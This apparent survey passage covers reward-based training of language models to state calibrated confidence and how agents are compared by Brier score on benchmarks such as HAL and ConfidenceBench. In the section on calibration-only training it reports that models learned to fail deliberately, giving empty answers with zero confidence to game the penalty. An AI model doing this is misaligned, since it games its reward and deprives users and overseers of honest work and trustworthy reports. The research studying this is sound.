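Damani and colleagues call training on this reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They proved the result mentioned earlier, that at λ = 1 the model earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce this behavior, or that the model has enough information to estimate its chances well, so the method needs testing.

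For the main tests, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. One had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified, the dataset with missing passages described earlier. The other had 15,000 math problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error.

The model made 32 attempts at each question. In each attempt it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. It received a separate reward for putting these parts in the right order. A second copy of the model, trained on accuracy alone for comparison, stated a confidence only when tested.

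### Results on familiar questions

The researchers tested the HotpotQA models on 1,000 new questions with both relevant passages present.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
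| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLCR reduced expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. Its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 questions.

The accuracy-only model's Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate of 37%, and its AUROC is at chance level. A model that claimed certainty about every answer would get the same numbers, and this one almost always reported confidence between 0.9 and 1. That makes it a weak baseline. RLCR would have had a Brier score of about 0.235 if it had reported 0.62 every time, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 comes from no longer claiming certainty. Only about 0.025 comes from telling right answers from wrong ones.

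The written analysis improved calibration, but the reward improved it more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 and its average reply shrank from 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 113. When they asked the model trained only on accuracy to write an analysis, its ECE fell just from 0.37 to 0.34.

The method worked less well on other models. With OLMo-2-7B, another open model, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09, but the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant report's. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23, and the Brier score of 0.28 was worse than a constant report's.

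### Results on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues also tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six datasets they had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy only, with a separate confidence classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
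| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Training on accuracy alone made calibration on these datasets worse than before training, whereas RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error. But an ECE of 0.21 is still large for anyone who wants to act on the model's stated confidence. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the RLCR model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 1, although only one could be right.

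The accuracy-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, one of the six datasets, but only because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100% and all the models got about 90% of that dataset's questions right.

### A separate model for the confidence

The confidence classifier in these tables is a second model, with 7 billion parameters, that Damani and colleagues trained to read the accuracy-only model's solutions and predict which were right. On familiar HotpotQA questions it came close to RLCR. On familiar mathematics it did better than RLCR, with the same ECE (0.10), a lower Brier score (0.15 against 0.17) and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

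The classifier does worse on unfamiliar material. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found the same weakness when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. A separate estimator's AUROC fell from 0.83 on mathematics to 0.57 on other subjects, while RLCR's fell from 0.76 to 0.66. Using a classifier also requires running two large models instead of one. It could still be the better choice for an agent with one well-known job, because it doesn't change the agent's answers.

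### Accuracy lost after a supervised warm-up

In mathematics, the RLCR model's analyses of its own uncertainty were vague and rarely mentioned particular steps. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first gave the model supervised training on 500 examples, each pairing one of the model's own solutions with an analysis written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then applied reinforcement learning as before.

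The warm-up gave the best calibration on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.08. But on five unfamiliar datasets, accuracy with the warm-up was 43.8%, lower than the 50.9% for RLCR without it and the 52.5% for accuracy-only training.

Damani and colleagues read the model's replies and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. They had first suspected that it had forgotten what it knew. When they added a short warning to the prompt not to put numbers in the answer space for non-mathematical questions, accuracy rose to 49.8%, so most of the loss was a habit picked up from mathematics training. The ECE rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21.

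### Whether the two goals interfere

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration sets the two goals against each other. In their proof, they consider all the replies a model might give to one question and assume that right replies tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. An update that improves accuracy makes right replies more common, which raises the average confidence. But if the model is overconfident, better calibration requires a lower average, so the updates for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions.

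The proof's weak point is that it holds the success rate fixed when it works out how to improve calibration. Suppose a model is right half the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. If training raises its success rate to 60% without changing those two confidences, its average confidence rises to 0.86, but the gap shrinks to 0.26. Making right replies more common can never raise the average confidence by more than it raises the success rate, because confidence only runs from 0 to 1.

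RLCR's reward doesn't produce the predicted conflict in overconfident models either. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81, a difference of 1.8 points, compared with 1 point under accuracy alone. At confidence c, the difference is 2c, so the penalty strengthens the incentive to be right when confidence is above 0.5 and weakens it when confidence is below 0.5. By this arithmetic, any interference should appear on hard questions, where an honest model has little confidence.

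The measured accuracies suggest some interference. The table compares models trained on accuracy alone with models trained on the combined reward at λ = 1, each tested on the kind of question it was trained on.

| Tested by | Model | Training questions | Accuracy only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
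| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |

The combined reward lowered accuracy in every row, and also in all four comparisons that Tan and colleagues ran on a smaller Qwen model, where the losses were 0.3 to 1.8 points. Most of these losses could individually be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce twelve losses in twelve comparisons. The claim that calibration training doesn't reduce accuracy is therefore slightly too strong. The usual loss seems to be a point or two, but it can be much larger, as with Llama-8B, which lost 7.4 points.

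Lee and Lee's mathematics results fit the idea that the accuracy loss occurs on hard questions. Llama-8B, which solved 33% of the problems before training, lost 7.4 points, while Qwen2.5-7B (41%) lost 2.0 and Qwen3-8B (56%) lost 0.6. Ma and colleagues likewise found that RLCR lost accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of very hard competition problems. OLMo-2 is an exception, since it lost only 0.4 points on HotpotQA despite a starting accuracy of 16%. If hard questions are the cause, a penalty weight below 1 should reduce the loss, which a developer can easily test.

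### Separating the reward for answers from the reward for confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, trains accuracy and calibration at the same time but with separate rewards. The reward for a correct answer changes only how the model writes its reasoning and answer, while a second reward changes only how it writes its confidence.

The second reward compares an attempt's stated confidence with both its own verdict and the group's success rate. The group rate is a steadier target, because averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to an eighth. But it is the same for every attempt in the group, so it can teach the model which questions are hard but not which of its answers are wrong.

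On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. Its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. These results are good evidence that separate rewards can protect accuracy on hard problems, though the proof doesn't explain why.

DCPO is the published method that Tan and colleagues criticized for using an absolute gap instead of a squared one. This fault matters less when the target is a group's success rate. With eight attempts and a success probability of 0.7, the confidence report that minimizes the average absolute gap is 0.75, but when the target is a single verdict, it is 1. Squaring the gap would remove the fault entirely.

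### How GRPO's division step can cause overconfidence

After subtracting the group's average reward, standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step not listed above. This is meant to make questions with large and small rewards count about equally. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show that this division can make a model severely overconfident even under a strictly proper scoring rule.

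They studied models that forecast uncertain events, so all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Their reward was logarithmic, but the same arithmetic works with the Brier rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a model makes three forecasts: 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The table gives each forecast's advantage, averaged over both outcomes.

| Forecast | Average advantage without the division | With the division |
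|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the highest average advantage to a forecast of 0.8 instead of the honest 0.7. If the event happens, the penalties for forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it doesn't, they are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The division therefore multiplies the advantages by about 20 when the event happens but by only about 9 when it doesn't. Training then penalizes exaggeration too little, because an exaggerated forecast loses points only when the event doesn't happen.

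When the forecasts in a group are close together, the division removes almost all information about the size of the penalty and leaves only its direction. Training then pushes the model's confidence up each time the event happens and down about equally hard each time it doesn't. If the event happens more than half the time, confidence keeps rising until it reaches the top of the scale. A penalty based on absolute error creates the same incentive.

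Bereket and Leskovec simulated this with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own probability of "yes". With the division, the model gave the highest available forecast in every category where "yes" was more likely than not, and the lowest in every other. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which had to predict whether disrupting a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The correct answers came from laboratory experiments. The ECE was 0.292 with division by the standard deviation and 0.036 without it. Two other training algorithms that don't use this division also gave well-calibrated forecasts. Accuracy was almost the same throughout, at 67% or 68%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration.

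The risk of bias is smaller when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because most of the spread then comes from the verdicts and the division rescales the whole group alike. But if a model gives the same answer in every attempt, all the attempts share a verdict and the bias can return. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division. Anyone who trains on a Brier penalty with ready-made GRPO software should first check whether it applies the division.

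### Training on calibration alone

Rewarding Doubt, a method that Tan and colleagues describe, rewards only the stated confidence. It uses a logarithmic penalty, clipped so that it can't become infinite. Damani and colleagues built two Brier versions of this approach, both starting from a model that had already trained on accuracy. They also tested a reward that pays 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. These are the results on HotpotQA:

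| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone, applied to the whole reply | 0% | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier penalty alone, applied to the analysis and confidence | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

When the penalty applied to the whole reply, the model learned to fail deliberately by giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Applying the penalty only to the analysis and confidence did not reduce accuracy, but the model learned little beyond its average success rate. Its Brier score was 0.24, about what it would get by reporting the same confidence every time.

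Damani and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The accuracy training may have left the model with too little variety in its replies to learn from, or learning both skills together may help each. The second reason contradicts Ma and colleagues' claim. DCPO also separates the rewards, but it trains both skills from the start, so its success suggests that the order of training may matter more than whether the rewards are separate.

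From the reward for abstaining, the model learned only to judge whether its chance of success was above one half. This slightly improved calibration across the full range of confidences, lowering the ECE from 0.37 to 0.31.

### Supervised training on a Brier loss

A developer can also train a model's confidence without reinforcement learning. In *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question, and the grader marks the answer right or wrong. Just before the model writes its confidence, the method reads the probability the model gives to each whole number from 0 to 100. It computes the Brier score each number would get and averages the 101 scores, weighted by those probabilities. Training adjusts the model to lower this average.

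Reinforcement learning scores only the confidence that the model samples, while ConfTuner scores all 101 possible values at once, so the model learns more from each answer. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of success. ConfTuner computes the loss after the answer has been graded, so the loss gives the model no incentive to fail on purpose or to answer better.

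Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | Average ECE on the other four, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.23, 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.31, 0.25 |

The gains for Llama and Ministral are comparable to RLCR's. Qwen2.5-7B remained badly overconfident after ConfTuner, although RLCR brought a model from the same family to 0.03. The two studies used different versions of the model and different HotpotQA questions, so this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning works better. Still, a developer should test ConfTuner on their own model before relying on it. The method takes few resources to try, and it suits a model whose answers are already good enough.

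### Asking about the reasoning as well as the answer

In Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, the model reports the usual confidence c in its answer and a second confidence, r, that its reasoning is sound. The reward is the combined reward with λ = 1, minus an extra penalty that grows with (c − r)² if the answer is right and with r² if it is wrong.

| Model trained on mathematics | Reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
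|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC did better than RLCR on every measure here. It recovered most of the accuracy RLCR lost on Qwen2.5-7B and more than half of the loss on Llama-8B.

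However, the two extra penalties together make the reward improper. Suppose each has a weight of 1 and the answer has an even chance of being right. The reward penalizes a high r when the answer is wrong, so the model does best to keep r low. When the answer is right, the reward penalizes c for being far above r, which pulls c down too. The model therefore does best to report c = 0.4 for the answer and r = 0.2 for the reasoning, although the honest value of c is 0.5. Smaller weights reduce this effect.

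A pull toward lower confidence will improve the ECE of almost any overconfident model, so it may account for part of RL-ARC's advantage on unfamiliar subjects. It can't account for all of it, because when Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, the ECE on other subjects was 0.15, slightly better than the 0.16 they got with both. With that penalty alone, the model loses nothing by setting r to 0, and reporting c honestly is still its best choice. A developer who wants a strictly proper reward could therefore use this simpler version and lose very little.

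### Several answers with probabilities

The methods above train a model to give one answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. A right answer earns one point, and each confidence can lose at most a third of a point, so the penalty's weight is well below the level at which a model could gain by answering wrong on purpose.

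| Questions | Version | First answer right | ECE of the first answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Medical diagnosis | Three answers | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | One answer | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | Three answers | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| Short programs | One answer | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| Short programs | Three answers | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

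Puri and colleagues ran the one-answer version three times to get three answers, but it often gave the same answer again. The three-answer version found more of the correct diagnoses, because a patient's symptoms can fit several diagnoses. But its first answer was correct less often than the one-answer version's, which matters if someone acts on the first answer alone.

On HotpotQA-Modified, the model's three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, so calibrated confidences would have added up to about 0.27 on average. Instead, they tended to add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes does. In principle, the model could have tried lower confidences during training and learned to give them, but Puri and colleagues found that this did not happen. A developer could get around the problem by asking for a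 fourth number, the probability that none of the answers is right.

### Larger models

These experiments trained open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The studies don't document how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their leading models, so it is unclear whether any frontier developer uses a Brier penalty in training. The loss of accuracy may also differ at that scale. A stronger model should have low honest confidence on fewer questions, so the penalty should reduce its accuracy less, but Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models may learn sooner to fail deliberately when a reward allows it.

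## Comparing agents by their Brier scores

Two equally good forecasters will rarely get the same Brier score on a limited set of tasks. Before ranking agents, a grader has to estimate how large a gap luck could produce and how much of each score comes from wrong verdicts rather than wrong forecasts.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose every task has a 0.9 chance of success. An honest report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a report of 1.0. The average difference is only 0.01, but on a single task the report of 1.0 scores 0.01 better if the task succeeds and 0.19 worse if it fails.

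Those two results are 0.20 apart, so the gap has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06. Over N tasks, the standard error of the average gap is 0.06/√N. The expected gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors when N is 144. More generally, if one report is honest and the other is off by d, the number of tasks needed is 16p(1 − p)/d². Detecting an error of 0.05 instead of 0.1 therefore takes four times as many tasks, or 576.

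This calculation assumes that both reports face the same outcomes, as when a grader tries two confidence prompts on the same finished work. If two agents attempt separate sets of tasks, chance differences in their outcomes no longer cancel. The per-task penalty has a variance of 0.0576 for the agent that reports 0.9 and 0.09 for the agent that reports 1.0. With N tasks per agent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.1476/N), so the gap reaches two standard errors at about 5,900 tasks per agent.

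Most comparisons fall between these extremes, because two agents that attempt the same tasks succeed on many of the same ones. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the number is about 3,000. To get the standard error, the grader should subtract one agent's penalty from the other's on each task, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by √N. Calculating a separate standard error for each agent and combining the two would lose the precision gained by using the same tasks.

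With 144 tasks, the observed gap will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. A grader who wants an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold needs about 290 tasks. A leaderboard also compares many pairs of agents at once. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs, so about five pairs would appear to differ at the usual 95% level even if all the agents were equally good.

### Repeated runs and resampling

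An agent may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, so some graders run each task several times. Five runs of 100 tasks give 500 penalties, but they contain less information than 500 different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. With T tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average penalty is

B/T + W/(TK),

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the W part. With B and W both at 0.03, the standard errors are as follows:

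| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 0.024 |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 0.019 |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 0.011 |

If the grader can get new tasks, they are therefore a better use of money than new runs of existing tasks. Repeated runs are still useful for roughly estimating p for each task. An agent that reports 0.95 on every run of a task but succeeds on three runs out of five is probably overconfident.

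Resampling by task gives an interval without a formula. The grader draws T tasks at random from the original T, allowing repeats, and keeps every run of each drawn task for both agents. The grader then recalculates the gap between the agents and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the interval. If several tasks come from the same program, the grader should draw whole programs instead. The method also works for skill scores and AUROC, which have no simple standard error. With only 20 or 30 tasks, it tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, used resampling on paired differences to decide which methods of estimating confidence had really outperformed the others.

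### Grading errors

An agent can forecast perfectly and still get a poor Brier score from a grader that makes mistakes. Suppose the grader flips a share e of its verdicts in both directions. An answer passes if it is right and the grader leaves the verdict alone, or if it is wrong and the grader flips the verdict. The chance of passing is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p,

and this is the report with the best expected score. With e at 0.05, an agent that is certain of its answer should report 0.95. An agent with p = 0.9 should report 0.86, and one that is certain it failed should report 0.05.

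An agent that ignores the flips and reports p loses little by doing so, at most e², or 0.0025 here. But the flips themselves raise its Brier score, and they do the most damage to strong agents:

| Success probability, reported honestly | Brier score, perfect grader | Brier score, 5% of verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.058 |

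For the strongest agent in the table, more than four-fifths of the measured Brier score comes from grading error. A benchmark that agents have nearly solved therefore needs a much more accurate grader than a hard benchmark does.

A grader who knows the grading error rate e can correct the average Brier score. Let M be the measured score and K the average of c² + (1 − c)² over all reported confidences c. The corrected score is (M − eK)/(1 − 2e). For the agent that reports 0.9, this is (0.122 − 0.05 × 0.82)/0.9 = 0.09, the score a perfect grader would have given. The correction assumes that grading errors are equally common at every confidence level.

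Graders usually estimate e by checking a sample by hand. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues found that the model judge agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. That would put e between 0.05 and 0.10 if the experts were always right and the judge's errors were symmetric.

The agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors are symmetric. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and a judge agrees with the experts on 92. The eight disagreements could arise in very different ways:

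| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Best report if certainly right | Best report if certainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 8% | 8% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Too strict | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0 |
| Too lenient | 0% | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |

Suppose the judge rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones. An agent whose answer has probability p of being right then gets its best expected Brier score by reporting a confidence of b + (1 − a − b)p. Honest agents therefore look overconfident under a judge that is too strict and underconfident under one that is too lenient. A grader needs to estimate both error rates by checking the judge on enough right answers and enough wrong ones.

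Like an overly strict judge, a faulty answer key can mark correct work as wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared agents' results on the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench with their results on the 26 tasks left after removing those in which earlier work had found errors. In these tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. On the 26 clean tasks, almost every agent's confidence predicted its results better, and calibration improved most. Some agents had been justifiably confident in correct solutions that the faulty key marked wrong. Repeated runs don't average out such errors, because the key is wrong every time.

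A judge's errors are even worse when they follow the agent's own confidence. Suppose an agent reports 0.95 confidence on every task and is right on 75% of them. A judge that accepts all the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones passes 95% of the answers, which makes the agent look perfectly calibrated. An agent grading itself could easily grade this way, since it tends to believe its own mistakes.

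Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found evidence of this with a method that looks up how often a model's past reports on similar tasks were right. The method kept most of its benefit when a separate model, which agreed with the correct labels 91% of the time, judged those reports. When the model judged its own past work, the method did worse than a version that used no verdicts.

### Princeton's HAL reliability evaluation

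The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University, is one of the few public evaluations that use the Brier score as a main measure. Rabanser and colleagues used it to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April and May 2026. The agents attempted the 26 clean airline tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The protocol specifies five runs of each task. Error bars show one standard error in each direction, so doubling them gives a rough 95% interval.

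After each run, the agent reviews its full history and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The GAIA prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether the answer has the requested format, which makes sense because the grader compares the answer with a fixed key. Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent for its confidence because people who use leading models through ordinary interfaces usually can't see the models' internal probabilities. A separate judge would add cost, and a trained predictor would need labeled runs. If HAL's program can't parse the agent's reply, it estimates a confidence from the number of errors during the run. This keeps every task in the average, but the score then includes forecasts the agent never made.

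The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) measures predictability, an agent's ability to forecast its own success, as 1 minus the Brier score, so 1 is the best value and 0 the worst. Rabanser and colleagues chose the Brier score because it is proper and because it covers both calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures. According to its *Methodology* page, HAL also reports 1 − ECE and AUROC as diagnostics but doesn't average them in, because the Brier score already reflects calibration and discrimination. Predictability makes up a third of HAL's overall reliability score, and the rest comes from consistency across runs and robustness to changed conditions. HAL reports accuracy separately, so it has no penalty weight λ.

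Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but their predictability measure, 1 minus the Brier score, depends on it because the Brier score's uncertainty term varies with the success rate. Agents A and D from the earlier comparison would get predictability scores of 0.76 and 0.95, although neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 79.5% and a predictability of 0.844, which is a Brier score of 0.156. If the agent had reported 79.5% confidence on every task, its Brier score would have been 0.163 and its predictability 0.837. Its skill score relative to that baseline is therefore only about 0.04. The AUROC is 0.72, but its standard error is roughly 0.12 because the agent failed the equivalent of only about five tasks. That is too much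 uncertainty to establish that the true AUROC is above chance.

The same page reports outcome consistency, which can be used to estimate the standard error of the accuracy. HAL calculates outcome consistency by averaging (2s − 1)² over tasks, where s is the share of a task's runs that succeed. GPT-5.5 scores 0.829. Combined with its accuracy of 79.5%, this gives a variance in s between tasks of about 0.12 and a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The accuracy matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which suggests three runs of each task instead of five. Treating those 78 runs as independent would give a standard error of only 4.6 points.

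Across the 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent releases, with Claude models doing particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration and discrimination both declined modestly on GAIA's harder levels. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page concludes that graders have to measure the two separately.

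Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained for calibration deliberately, though they can't confirm it. Rising accuracy could also explain part of the improvement. If an agent reports 0.95 on every task, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.05 when its success rate rises from 60% to 90%. Higher accuracy alone doesn't improve AUROC in this way, which would fit the pattern on GAIA.

### ConfidenceBench results

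ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on short questions instead of agent tasks. The 200 questions in ConfidenceBench divide equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, finding a particular word in a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

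The skill scores and combined rewards in this table follow from the published accuracies and Brier scores, with λ = 1:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Skill score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 | 0.724 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 | 0.600 |
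| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 | 0.649 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.32 | 0.545 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.22 | 0.596 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.11 | 0.525 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.13 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.00 | 0.481 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | −0.03 | 0.327 |
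| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 | 0.186 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, isn't the best calibrated. Its Brier score is the same as Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, however, and the difference in ECE is within the variation between runs. The two Claude Opus versions give better evidence that accuracy and forecasting can come apart. Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.5, but its Brier score was lower by 0.046, and each model's score varied by only about 0.006 between runs.

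Five of the 15 models had Brier scores above 0.1875, the expected score for honest random guessing. A model can exceed that score and still report informative confidence, because the uncertainty term is 0.22 for a model that is right on 67% of questions, compared with 0.1875 for the guesser. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five, but its skill score is positive, so its confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better by reporting its success rate every time. Most of its confidence reports were either near 25% or above 80%.

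Newer Claude models had better Brier scores than older ones in both the Opus and Sonnet lines, but Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high setting.

The published variation between runs doesn't include variation from the choice of questions. If penalties have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across questions, the standard error with 200 questions is about 0.014, as large as the gap between GPT-5 Standard and the two leaders. The human result is also weak evidence because it comes from one volunteer, whose published accuracies in the four equal categories average 66% instead of 70.5%.

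High skill scores on this test may not carry over to agent work, either. A model can raise its resolution considerably by recognizing that a question is arithmetic or unknowable, but an agent repairing software has to find faults in work it already considers finished.

### Confidence on software and office tasks

Two studies from 2026 measured agents' confidence on longer tasks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence at the end of its run. The runs covered about 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and 732 tasks from AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs through simulated apps.

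| Model | Repairs: success rate | Repairs: ECE | Repairs: AUROC | Apps: success rate | Apps: ECE | Apps: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 0.18 | 0.83 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 0.14 | 0.76 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 0.11 | 0.79 | 72% | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Gemini's AUROC rose on both sets of tasks between versions 2.5 and 3.5, so discrimination doesn't stagnate in every case. The repair results also support the idea that higher accuracy explains much of the calibration gain. If both versions were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence only fell from about 0.81 to 0.76 while the success rate nearly doubled.

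Qwen3.5 had an AUROC of 0.76 on software repair but 0.58 on AppWorld. Failed runs in AppWorld often look successful, because every app can confirm an action the user did not want. An agent's result on software repair is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust it with office tasks.

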